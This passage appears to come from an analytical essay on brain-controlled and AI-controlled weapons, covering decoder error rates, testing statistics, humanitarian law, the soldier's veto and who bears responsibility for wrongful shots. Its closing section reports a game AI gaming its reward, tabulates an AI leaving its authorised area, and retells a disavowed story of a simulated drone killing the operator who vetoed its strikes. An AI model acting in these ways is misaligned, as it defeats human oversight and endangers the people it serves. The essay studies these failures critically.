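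A speech decoder can also pick up words that a person only imagines saying. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the speech-motor areas, which would make it hard for a decoder there to pick up private thoughts. But *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in four people with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, imagining a word produced a weaker version of the activity that came with trying to say it. A decoder trained only on attempted speech read imagined sentences better than chance in all three participants tested on sentences.

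The participants didn't need instructions to think in words. One of them had to memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move it, the researchers could decode the directions from a speech area of her brain, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do this when there was only one arrow, which gave her little to rehearse. As two others counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers that the software decoded rose. The researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, but one short command is enough to fire a weapon.

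Imagined movement has the same weakness. Agnessa Pedersen's start-up, Cerebionics, has tested an EEG control system with users in Ukraine. She says in Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) that doing something and thinking about doing it produce very similar signals. A soldier who only mentally rehearses or remembers firing a brain-controlled weapon may therefore fire it by accident.

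Kunz and colleagues found a way to make a speech decoder less likely to mistake imagined speech for attempted speech. Part of the brain activity, which they call the motor-intent dimension, differs between the two. They trained a decoder to label imagined sentences as silence, and in tests on recorded data it largely ignored them while still decoding attempted speech as well as before. They have not yet confirmed this in real-time use.

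This method would not help with the vehicle's imagined button press. The command is itself an imagined movement, so the decoder would have to distinguish a press the soldier intends as a command from one the soldier is only thinking about. The designer could require an attempted movement instead, but a healthy soldier's finger would then move, so a muscle sensor or an ordinary button could detect the command. A reactive interface has an even harder problem because it acts on a response the soldier did not choose to give.

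### Drift, fatigue, stress and movement

Brain signals also drift, which puts a decoder's settings out of date. The signals drift from day to day in Pedersen's system, and even within a session in implants. Kunz and colleagues subtracted the average activity from each block of recordings to correct for this, and one participant's decoder kept retraining while he used it.

A small drift in the scores can greatly increase the false-alarm rate, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the idle scores. If the idle scores follow a normal distribution, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above their average. If that average then rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.48%, and the eight-hour watch brings about 138 unintended commands instead of 29. If the average falls, the decoder misses more real commands, which the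 user will at least notice.

Fatigue and stress can also shift the scores, and calibration in a quiet room includes neither. Jaw and neck muscles, eye movements and blinks produce voltages at the scalp that can be much larger than those from the brain. A soldier under fire is likely to clench their jaw, turn their head and blink while the gun is ready to fire.

Under Pedersen's safeguard, the system should do nothing when its confidence is low. This works for weak or ambiguous signals but less well for a clenched jaw or a vivid mental rehearsal, because a trained model can give a high confidence score to a pattern absent from its training data.

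### Error rates in experiments

Few recent studies give the number of unintended activations per hour of idle time. *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs* (2025) notes that studies are hard to compare because the detection rate depends heavily on how many false positives per minute the designers allow. It cites two earlier EEG experiments, by Niazi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, that reported both the detection rate and the number of false positives per minute. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a robot arm, built by Zhou and colleagues, that users control through eye signals and the brain's response to flickering lights.

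The table sets these results beside those of Kunz and colleagues. The last column converts them to an eight-hour watch where that is possible.

| Interface and participants | Task | Reported result | Unintended activations in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, 15 healthy people (Niazi and colleagues) | Raising the foot at the ankle, without prompts | 55.4% of movements detected, 11.4 false positives a minute | About 5,500 |
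| EEG, nine healthy people (Xu and colleagues) | Movement detection | Over 80% detected, under 2 false positives a minute | Up to 960 |
| EEG with eye signals (Zhou and colleagues) | Free spelling with a 15-command interface | 92.4% accuracy, 1.25% false positives | 360, if the rate applied to one judgement a second |
| Implants, three people (Kunz and colleagues) | Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14% to 33% of words wrong | Not measured |
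| Implants, two people (Kunz and colleagues) | Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26% to 54% of words wrong | Not measured |

Niazi's and Xu's teams each trained their decoders on about ten minutes of data per person, and they weren't building weapons. More training and a stricter threshold would reduce false positives, but two a minute is about 33 times the rate in the example watch, so the assumed 0.1% is low for scalp recordings. The implants record a much richer signal, but their word error rates measure how well the software transcribed sentences people were deliberately imagining, not how often it would produce a word when someone was thinking about something else.

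Zhou's team also reduced errors by having software do more of the work. In a test where users had the arm reach for a drink, grasp it and bring it to them, direct control took an average of 28.9 commands, 2.25 of them wrong. When computer vision handled part of the movement, the averages fell to 9.4 commands and 0.35 errors. This is a good reason to let software keep the example vehicle on the road, but a poor reason to let it choose targets, since there are fewer errors only because the person decides less. The review suggests that future research should measure how false positives and misses add up over several hours or days, as a military watch would require.

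### Unlocking the decoder with a thought

Kunz and colleagues also tested a mental lock, which suppressed all output unless the software detected an imagined keyword at the start of a sentence. The team chose "chittychittybangbang" because it is phonetically complex and people rarely say it. A participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, silently spoke 40 sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, each once with the keyword and once without, while the software decoded them in real time. The software responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%).

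That is a very good result for a speech aid but weak evidence for a weapon. The percentage combines missed keywords with false unlocks, and only the 40 trials without the keyword could produce a false unlock. If the one error was a false unlock, the observed rate was 2.5%. If it was a missed keyword, there were no false unlocks, but zero in 40 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

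The trials also used sentences that the participant was told to imagine, so they didn't test the method during hours of wandering thought. The keyword goes through the same electrodes and software as the command, so one fault could affect both. A soldier might also unlock the gun by reminding themselves not to think of the keyword. The method is promising for stopping a communication device from voicing private thoughts, and it could be one of several safeguards in a steering system, but it is not an independent check on firing a gun.

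### Using the brain's response to an error

Another approach is to detect a misread command afterward from the user's reaction. When people see a machine do something they didn't want, their EEG can show a characteristic response within a fraction of a second, which researchers call an error-related potential. A second decoder could look for this response and reverse the command if it finds one.

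That could help with steering. If the vehicle starts to turn left by mistake, the software could straighten the wheels after the soldier notices but before the soldier consciously corrects it. For a gun, the response comes too late, because it begins only once the soldier has seen the error. The designer would have to show the soldier the decoded command and delay the shot long enough to record the reaction, which would use up the time the brain link was supposed to save.

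The second decoder would also make errors. If it caught four out of five unintended commands, about six of the 29 in the example watch would still get through. Whenever it wrongly detected a reaction, it would cancel a command that the soldier meant. The two decoders might also make errors at the same time, since a loose electrode or a burst of muscle activity can disturb both.

*Investigating the cortical effect of false positive feedback on motor learning* (2025) deals with a related problem in rehabilitation, where a robot that responds to imagined movement can also respond when it shouldn't. To check the system, the researchers compared trials in which the robot responded correctly with trials in which it didn't respond. Healthy participants showed a stronger drop in the brain rhythms associated with movement when the robot responded. This supports the claim that the robot was following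 the intended signal, but a weapon designer would instead need to know how reliably software can recognise the user's reaction to a wrong response.

### How long a test has to run

Testing exposes a bad decoder quickly. If it issues 29 unintended commands per watch, the first one appears after about 17 minutes on average. Showing that such commands are very rare takes much longer.

If unintended activations occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per *N* hours, a test must be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would get through without an error only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−*T*/*N*) = 0.05 gives *T* = *N* × ln 20, or about 3*N*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

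To show that a link activates by mistake less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a mistaken activation. To show that it does so less than once in 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000, which would take a hundred soldiers, each standing an eight-hour watch every day, just over a year. If one mistaken activation occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4,700 hours for the first limit and 470,000 for the second.

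Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of use. An error rate measured with one soldier in a calm laboratory is a poor guide to the rate in combat, or with another soldier whose brain signals differ. If a decoder retrains during use, as one of Kunz's did, its test results may no longer apply. A test of random errors also doesn't cover signals that someone forges on purpose.

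Replaying old recordings through a new decoder saves time, but replaying the same hour a thousand times provides only one hour of evidence about how people's brains behave. A better way to measure very low failure rates is to test each safeguard separately. If the decoder issues one unintended command per hour and an interlock wrongly lets through one in 10,000, the combination fails about once in 10,000 hours. Testers can measure each of those two rates in a reasonable time. Multiplying them is valid only if the decoder and interlock fail independently, so testers also have to look for anything that could make both fail at once.

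### NeuroDoctrine's claim of 98%

NeuroDoctrine, a start-up founded in 2026, illustrates why a claimed accuracy figure needs this scrutiny. At a demonstration in Manchester in late September, an operator steered three small commercial drones with his hands in his pockets. He wore a headband with dry electrodes over the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) reports that the company's website claims 98% accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator. According to the article, the company has published no test data for these figures and has not said how many people it tested.

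The demonstration shows that someone can steer drones this way in a courtyard. The operator starts a pre-programmed task and the drones' software carries it out, so a successful flight requires only a few correct commands.

The 98% could be the share of prompted commands that the software identified correctly, in which case it doesn't measure how often the software detects a command when the operator isn't giving one. Or it could be the share of all classifications that were correct. If the software classifies the signal once a second, the remaining 2% would come to 576 errors in an eight-hour watch. If the operator gave only five commands in that time, nearly all of those errors would be unintended activations. The figure is also imprecise if it comes from few trials. A company could get 98% from 49 correct answers out of 50, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 89%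 to almost 100%. If one operator really does control 500 machines, a single misread command could affect many of them.

It is also unclear how often the headband would need to be recalibrated. The founder, Zied Tayeb, says that adapting it to a new person takes about six hours. If the user's signals drift and this has to be repeated often, it would take up most of a watch. Nexithon Technologies says that dry electrodes pick up more interference from movement than electrodes with gel, and that tired eyes weaken the signal over a long session. Tayeb's company hasn't said whether it uses flickering targets, which can be accurate but are tiring to use. If it does, looking too long at the wrong light could be misread as a command.

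Tayeb has a doctorate in neurotechnology and more than ten first-author papers, according to London Tech Week's *Zied Tayeb*, so he will know what a proper test involves. Testers would have to report how many people wore the headband, how many hours they spent giving no commands, and how many commands the software issued in that time. They would also have to repeat the measurement on later days without recalibrating, with users who were tired, stressed and moving.

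## Checking that the operator decides and can stop the act

Even if a reactive interface detected every brain response correctly, the gun would still fire before the soldier had made a decision. Anyone judging a link therefore has to check, as well as the decoder's accuracy, whether the operator decides on each use of force and can still stop it.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon or means of warfare, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not a particular attack. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, reported that only nine of the treaty's 158 parties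 had set up formal procedures and that states usually keep the results secret, so outsiders might not learn why a brain-controlled gun passed a review.

The example vehicle carries an ordinary machine gun, so Koecke first has to show that Article 36 covers the brain link. She argues that the soldier is not a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument and the soldier remains free to disconnect, but is part of a weapon *system*. An enemy can fire a captured rifle but can't use the vehicle by capturing the soldier, because it responds only to that soldier's brain. The soldier is therefore both a combatant and a component, and the review has to cover the brain, decoder, vehicle and gun together.

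The capture argument is weak, since a rifle with a fingerprint lock also works only for its owner, and we wouldn't call the owner's thumb part of the weapon. Her conclusion that a review is needed still holds, because a decoder that determines when a gun fires is a new component.

The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The soldier must recognise regular troops, irregular fighters and civilians who have temporarily lost their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and spare all other civilians. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

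Koecke finds that the active interface, which she calls Mode A, lets the soldier follow both rules. As with any remote-controlled gun, the soldier can hesitate and keep watching before imagining the button press. The reactive interface, her Mode B, prevents this because it fires before the soldier is aware of the target.

She also cites a 2017 US Army study in which participants saw a rapid series of images and had to respond to people with guns but not to people without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. At those rates, the vehicle's 7,200 images an hour would produce 360 to 864 errors, presumably a mixture of missed targets and shots at unarmed people. Spotting a gun is also easier than judging whether someone is a lawful target, since civilians may carry guns, as the goatherd in Sharkey's example did.

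### Why Koecke rejects the reactive interface

A more accurate interface might overcome those error rates, so Koecke makes an argument that would apply even to a very good one. She borrows the idea of *meaningful human control* from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it stands for the disputed minimum of human judgement over the use of force. The term doesn't appear in the Protocol. She uses it as shorthand for a person's ability to make a weapon comply with the targeting rules. Her argument has six steps:

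1. A weapon is lawful only if its user can apply distinction and proportionality in normal use.
2. If the user does not consciously command each shot, some other form of meaningful control has to ensure this.
3. Control is meaningful if the user's intention to hit only lawful targets leads to that result with reasonable certainty.
4. Testing the soldier's unconscious responses beforehand does not provide enough certainty. Article 57 of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians during operations, and an obvious precaution is available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously.
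5. The soldier must therefore be able to supervise the unconscious response and cancel the attack.
6. With a reactive interface this is impossible, because the signal that fires the gun comes before awareness.

Military necessity could excuse the lack of a precaution, but she rejects the speed of combat as a justification. She establishes what supervision involves with three tests that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik drew from comparing the literature.

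| Test | What the soldier needs | Koecke's verdict on the reactive interface |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | To understand the mission, the interface, and when their own unconscious responses tend to be wrong | Passes, after enough simulator testing |
| Choice of weapon | To judge whether the interface suits the situation, and leave it off if it doesn't | Passes |
| Control during use | To adjust limits, such as the number of targets the gun may shoot in a given time, and to abort an attack | Passes on the limits, fails on aborting |

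The pass for awareness is lenient because soldiers cannot observe their own unconscious responses. They would have to rely on statistics from a simulator, which could be misleading in a real town.

### Testing the argument

Koecke is too lenient with the active interface by her own standard. If control means that lawful intentions reliably lead to lawful results, the decoder matters as much as the soldier's state of mind. In the hypothetical eight-hour watch, the soldier chose to fire five times, and the decoder issued about 29 more commands that the soldier did not intend. The soldier therefore had no control over most of the shots. An active interface can pass a review only if unintended activations are rare enough, and reviewers have to measure how often they occur.

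The demand for a veto should also be narrower. Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell, but both are lawful because someone consciously chose the target before firing. A soldier with a reactive interface chooses to switch it on but never makes a decision about the person it shoots. The main objection is to the lack of that decision, and a veto matters because it would give the soldier a late chance to decide.

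Her claim that the reactive interface can at best match the active one in following the rules is also weak. It is plausible for a single soldier, but Noll describes a DARPA-supported study in which the combined brain signals of several people looking at the same images performed better than individual users. If a group's unconscious responses spared more civilians than one soldier's conscious decisions, the duty of care might favour the reactive interface. The study doesn't show that they would, since it compared groups with single users of the same kind of interface, not with people who had time to think.

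Koecke accepts that an autonomous weapon might follow the targeting rules better than a human. Her argument could therefore justify banning a reactive brain link while allowing an AI that nobody can veto, provided the AI makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

She also acknowledges that some lawyers would object to her use of precautions, because they would consider precautions only when judging a specific attack. On that view, a state could lawfully develop and buy a reactive interface, but its commanders would have to justify each use. Whether they could do so would depend heavily on the target. An interface that can fire only at incoming drones, well away from people, hardly raises the problem of distinction. For a machine gun in an inhabited area, both views lead to much the same result, because a commander could hardly justify removing the soldier's decision in order to save a few tenths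 of a second.

### Noll's stricter view

Noll does not think an unconscious response could apply the law at all. Judging proportionality requires imagination, because the harm hasn't happened yet. It also requires reasoning, because someone has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage without a common unit. He finds it hard to see how either could happen unconsciously and at the necessary speed. The brain may detect a figure in 200 milliseconds, but working out the figure's legal status is a further step, which the soldier should ideally be able to explain afterwards in words. The abstract of the published version of *Weaponising neurotechnology* adds that applying the law presupposes cognition "embodied in one single human being and coupled to language", which would also rule out the pooled interface.

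Noll uses a thought experiment to ask what people would lose if they left legal judgement to a machine. Researchers record the brain activity, eye movements and spoken judgements of legal experts during simulated attacks, and turn the patterns into software. The experts correct the software's mistakes until it is ready to control a weapon, which then alerts a human commander only in unusual cases. Noll accepts that if the mind is nothing more than the firing of neurons, a state using this weapon would be applying the law, but he does not recommend building it.

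Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't debate with themselves either. She cites the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which allows a fairly broad margin of judgement and treats proportionality mainly as a matter of common sense and good faith. She therefore leaves open whether an unconscious estimate could be proportionate, but objects that the soldier can't guide, predict or veto it.

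They disagree about what it means to apply a rule. If it means reaching the right results, testing can show whether someone does so, and Noll's standard is too strict, since it would count against a trained soldier who shoots within half a second of an attacker raising a rifle. If it means acting for reasons, even excellent test results are irrelevant.

A middle position is that soldiers must be able to change course when a reason appears, for example by lowering the rifle on seeing that the supposed attacker is holding a spade, but don't need to put the law into words before every shot. Koecke comes close to this when she asks that the soldier be "reason-responsive". A soldier with a rifle can often change course even in a fast exchange, but not if the soldier's recognition response has already fired the gun.

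### How late a person can cancel a movement

People often cancel an action they are about to perform. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) gives the example of someone about to cross a road who stops because a car suddenly appears. It is harder to tell whether people can still stop once the brain has begun to prepare the movement. EEG recordings show a slow build-up of activity, called the *readiness potential*, before movements that people make at a time of their own choosing. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that this build-up begins before people report an intention to move, but he thought they could still veto the movement.

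*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a "duel" between ten people and a computer. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a green light came on, and after about two seconds the participants could press a floor button with their foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light signalled them to stop.

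In the first phase of the experiment, the red light came on at random, and the team used the EEG recordings to train a classifier to predict the presses. In the second phase, the computer switched on the red light when it detected a readiness potential. In the third, participants knew that the computer was predicting their movements and tried to outwit it.

Participants could cancel the movement if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it came on later, they could not avoid starting to move, but they may still have been able to stop before finishing. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports a test in which ten people tried to stop themselves pressing a key when a signal appeared. In about half of the successful attempts, sensors had already detected activity in the finger muscles. A rifle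 shooter may also be able to stop after their finger has started to tighten on the trigger.

The duel shows that the readiness potential is not a final decision. A weapon triggered by it would fire some shots that the shooter was about to cancel. Members of the same research group discuss this problem for cars in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016). They review an experiment in which 18 people in a simulator followed another car at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind it. Software used brain and muscle signals to detect that a driver was about to brake hard, and saved an estimated 130 milliseconds, or three to four metres of braking distance.

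They warn that such a shortcut may act on a premature intention and removes the chance of a last-moment veto, for example when a driver has just realised that it would be better to swerve. The risk may still be worth taking in a car, because unnecessary braking is often harmless, unlike firing a weapon unnecessarily.

The duel is weaker evidence about the two versions of the brain-controlled vehicle. Pressing a floor button has no consequences, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones, so a decision to kill might not produce it. Participants also had a red light to signal when to stop, whereas a soldier would have to notice a child stepping into view and recognize that as a reason to stop.

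The signals differ too. The readiness potential comes before a movement the person initiates. A reactive interface detects a response to an image, so the soldier has no movement to cancel and the 200-millisecond figure doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to the active interface either, because the experiment didn't test imagined movements. If the active interface's decoder needs a second or two of signal, the soldier can probably stop imagining the press before the score passes the threshold. A designer could allow time for this by requiring the soldier to sustain the command.

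### Adding a delay

A designer could also try to restore the veto by adding a delay to the reactive interface, which would highlight the target, count down and fire unless the soldier stopped it. In the key-press experiment, people needed about 216 milliseconds to stop after the signal appeared. A soldier in the vehicle would need at least that long, because they would first have to see which target the interface had selected and find a reason not to shoot.

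The table compares some possible delays with an ordinary button. The button's time and the last column are estimates.

| Set-up | Time from image to shot | What the soldier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive interface, no delay | 0.25–0.5 seconds | Nothing |
| Ordinary button | 0.5–1 second | Make a quick decision |
| Reactive interface, half-second delay | 0.75–1 second | Perhaps stop an obvious mistake |
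| Reactive interface, three-second delay | 3.25–3.5 seconds | Look again and stop the shot |

Half a second cancels most or all of the speed advantage, and it probably isn't enough for a proper veto. Noll reaches a similar conclusion about having a superior review each target, which he considers the only lawful way to use such a weapon.

Between 6 and 15 more images would appear during a three-second delay, and the soldier might have to stop several shots at once, so the system would have to pause the stream of images. It would also fire whenever the soldier failed to respond, so someone who was distracted, wounded or still studying the picture would shoot without having decided to.

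### Using the brain response to flag targets

The reactive signal is more useful if it only marks images for a person to examine, and the weapon fires only after that person approves the shot. Noll cites work under a DARPA programme for intelligence analysts that used brain responses to mark satellite images and speed up the search through them.

Suppose that one in a hundred of the vehicle's 7,200 images an hour shows an armed person. If the interface flags 90% of those and 5% of the other images, it produces about 421 flags, 65 of them correct. Looking at each flagged image for five seconds would take the operator 35 minutes, while looking at every image would take ten hours. The interface would miss about seven armed people, and most of its flags would be wrong, but because the operator checks each one, a wrong flag would waste five seconds instead of killing someone.

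This arrangement would satisfy Koecke's main objection, since a person would consciously decide on each target. But it may not need a brain interface, because image-recognition software can also flag pictures, without a soldier having to look at them for an hour. A buyer should ask for a test showing that the brain signal helps find targets the software misses.

### Whether a brain signal is a criminal act

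If the vehicle kills a civilian, a court may have to decide whether the soldier committed an act, because criminal law usually requires an act as well as a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template, defines an act as a bodily movement and does not count reflexes or convulsions as voluntary. A soldier who imagines pressing a button doesn't visibly move. Koecke leaves mental acts under international criminal law for later research. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, list criminal liability among the difficult questions raised by military neurotechnology.

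Courts could probably deal with cases where a soldier fires a gun through an active interface. The law doesn't punish mere thoughts, because they harm nobody and people can't always help having them. Neither reason applies to a soldier who deliberately gives a command to a gun, so a court could conclude that the soldier fired it by unusual means.

The brain response that triggers a reactive interface is closer to a reflex than to a deliberate act, but a court could consider whether an earlier act makes the operator liable. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver whose car killed four children while he was having an epileptic seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and chose to drive. A soldier who switches on a reactive interface near civilians, knowing that it often picks out the wrong people, makes a similar choice.

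### Intent when the decoder is wrong

Intent is a bigger obstacle. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events, so on most readings, knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

The decoder's error rate can therefore affect whether a death is a war crime. Someone who switches on a decoder that issues 29 unintended commands per watch knows that the gun will fire without being told to. If the vehicle is in a crowded street, they also know that it will probably hit people. With the stricter decoder, which issues one unintended command in about 35 watches, the same person only takes a risk that this will happen. If someone is killed, it might then be that nobody has committed a war crime, although national law could still treat the death as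 manslaughter or negligence.

Proving what caused an alleged accident would also be difficult. In a 2025 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Gielas points out that the cause could be the user's intention, a malfunction or a flaw in the decoding algorithm. She suggests that devices monitoring stress and mental workload could keep records that help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate.

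Such records could show that a soldier was exhausted, but they might not show whether the soldier meant to fire. The decoder experiments indicate that mentally rehearsing an action can produce much the same signals as commanding it. A soldier who had only thought about shooting might therefore be unable to prove it, and a guilty soldier could make the same claim. Gielas also warns that continuous monitoring would intrude on soldiers' private mental states. A physical switch that the soldier has to hold down while giving the command would provide clearer evidence of intent and record nothing about their thoughts.

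### Devices that also influence the soldier

A device that only reads the brain may misread the soldier's judgement. A two-way device also sends signals to the brain, so the judgement may not be the soldier's own. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that operators may not consciously notice these inputs and may be unable to distinguish them from their own thoughts.

Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, considers devices that detect a state such as anxiety or overload and stimulate the brain to correct it. He doesn't think they can implant motives or goals. He compares the devices to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. He also reports that some patients with deep-brain stimulation have felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll".

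Suppose such a device reduces a soldier's anxiety just as an ambiguous figure comes into view. The soldier consciously decides to fire, and the decoder reads the command correctly. Without the stimulation, the anxiety might have made the soldier wait, so the device has weakened the veto even though the command was genuine. This is a thought experiment, and feelings of estrangement in patients don't show that stimulation would change a soldier's decision to shoot. But a designer can easily avoid the problem by keeping the stimulation off while the gun is armed.

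Armed forces already alter soldiers' mental states with drugs, and they can still hold those soldiers responsible for their actions. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar, killing four of them. His lawyers cited the amphetamines that the Air Force gave its pilots to keep them awake. The Air Force reprimanded and fined him for dereliction of duty.

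### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

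A 2018 crash in Arizona fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road. The safety driver was supposed to watch and intervene but had been looking away. Uber disabled the car's emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but so were the people who relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

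The soldier in the active version of the vehicle would be even easier to blame, because the fatal command would appear to come from their own brain. In the AI version, the blame would fall on the supervisor with the stop button. If that supervisor has two seconds to understand a scene and react, the button serves more to assign blame than to prevent the shot.

### Whether anyone is responsible for an autonomous weapon

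If the AI vehicle has no supervisor, there may be nobody close enough to its decisions to be blamed for them. In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use such weapons for this reason. He says a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the system might choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. The commander who sent it out didn't make those choices either, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible.

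Sparrow is right about a sufficiently autonomous weapon if responsibility requires control over the particular death. But people often bear responsibility for risks they knowingly create. An officer who shells a crowded town is responsible for the deaths even without being able to predict which shell will kill whom. Similarly, a commander who knows that the AI vehicle confuses farmers' tools with rifles is responsible for sending it into farmland at harvest time. Sparrow's responsibility gap is then limited to errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Those will still occur, particularly when a trained model operates in conditions unlike its training data.

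Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. In a 2008 article on brain-controlled weapons, Stephen White proposed extending this doctrine to hold both commanders and the weapons' developers liable. Noll objects that the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime. White himself thinks prosecutors could not prove that the operator had a guilty mind, so on Noll's reading the commander has no crime to answer for.

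The objection holds against that doctrine but not against charging commanders for their own decisions. A commander who orders the use of a weapon knowing that it will hit civilians can be guilty of an unlawful attack even if no subordinate is guilty. Intent is again the difficulty, since the commander may have known only of a risk.

Developers are further from the killing and may have finished their work years earlier. Civil claims against them are also difficult, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This protection gives a decoder's maker a good reason to report the decoder's error rate. Much of the responsibility then passes to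 the officials who accept that rate.

The table can help investigators decide whom to examine first after a wrongful shot. It shows who had a real choice, but a court may not be able to convict that person.

| What went wrong | Who had a real choice | What investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier deliberately fired at a civilian | The soldier | A record of a separate physical step, such as holding a switch |
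| The decoder issued an unintended command, at its known error rate | The commander who sent the vehicle among civilians | The test results the commander had seen |
| The decoder made far more errors than its maker reported | The maker, and officials who didn't check | Original test data and records from the field |
| A reactive interface shot a bystander | The officials who approved it and the commander who used it | The legal review |
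| The AI chose a wrong target in unfamiliar conditions | The commander, if the conditions were foreseeable, and otherwise perhaps nobody | Written limits on where and when the AI may operate |

The state can be liable even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A state could hardly avoid this responsibility by blaming the decoder or the AI, since its own forces chose to deploy the weapon.

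## Judging an AI that controls the weapon

Commanders can answer for an AI's foreseeable errors only if someone has identified them beforehand. The model that controls the AI version of the example vehicle can fail in five main ways, and soldiers are also prone to most of them to some degree.

| Failure | Example in the AI vehicle | Does a human controller share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the scene | It takes a spade for a rifle | Yes, though different things fool people and models |
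| Conditions outside its training | It meets snow, or clothes it has never seen | Partly, but people more often notice that a situation is strange |
| Pursuing the objective in an unwanted way | It fires at doubtful targets because training rewarded hits | Yes, when commanders reward the wrong thing |
| Exceeding its authorised scope | It leaves its assigned area to reach a target | Yes, but discipline and fear of punishment restrain most soldiers |
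| Repeating one error in every copy | All the vehicles misread the same new kind of truck | Only in part, since soldiers share training but judge separately |

### Misread scenes and unfamiliar conditions

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures which features separate one label from another, whether or not those features are relevant to what the labels mean. If the pictures of fighters mostly came from roadblocks and those of civilians from markets, the model may partly learn to recognise roadblocks. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but is likely to mistake a farmer waiting at a roadblock for a fighter.

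In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes how a small change in conditions can make a detector fail. Engineers in a DARPA project trained a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is an anecdote, not a measured error rate. The detector failed by missing people, but in the vehicle, a similar gap in the training data could also make the model fire at a civilian in an unusual posture.

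A human guard would probably have wondered about a moving cardboard box. People misjudge unfamiliar scenes too, but they often notice that something is odd and can wait, ask or look from another angle. A simple classifier, like a brain decoder without a rest class, must assign every input to one of its categories, even an input unlike anything in its training data. Designers can add an "unfamiliar" category, but they have to test whether it works on things they didn't anticipate.

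The more freely an armed vehicle can move, the harder it is to test. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Testers then can't list the conditions it will meet. A Phalanx gun is much easier to test because it stays on its ship.

### Pursuing the stated objective in an unwanted way

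A model can also correctly identify what is in the scene and still do something its makers didn't want, because they rewarded the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, while the boat kept crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

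The best-known story of an AI-controlled weapon killing its operator is a thought experiment. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for vetoing strikes. He later said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

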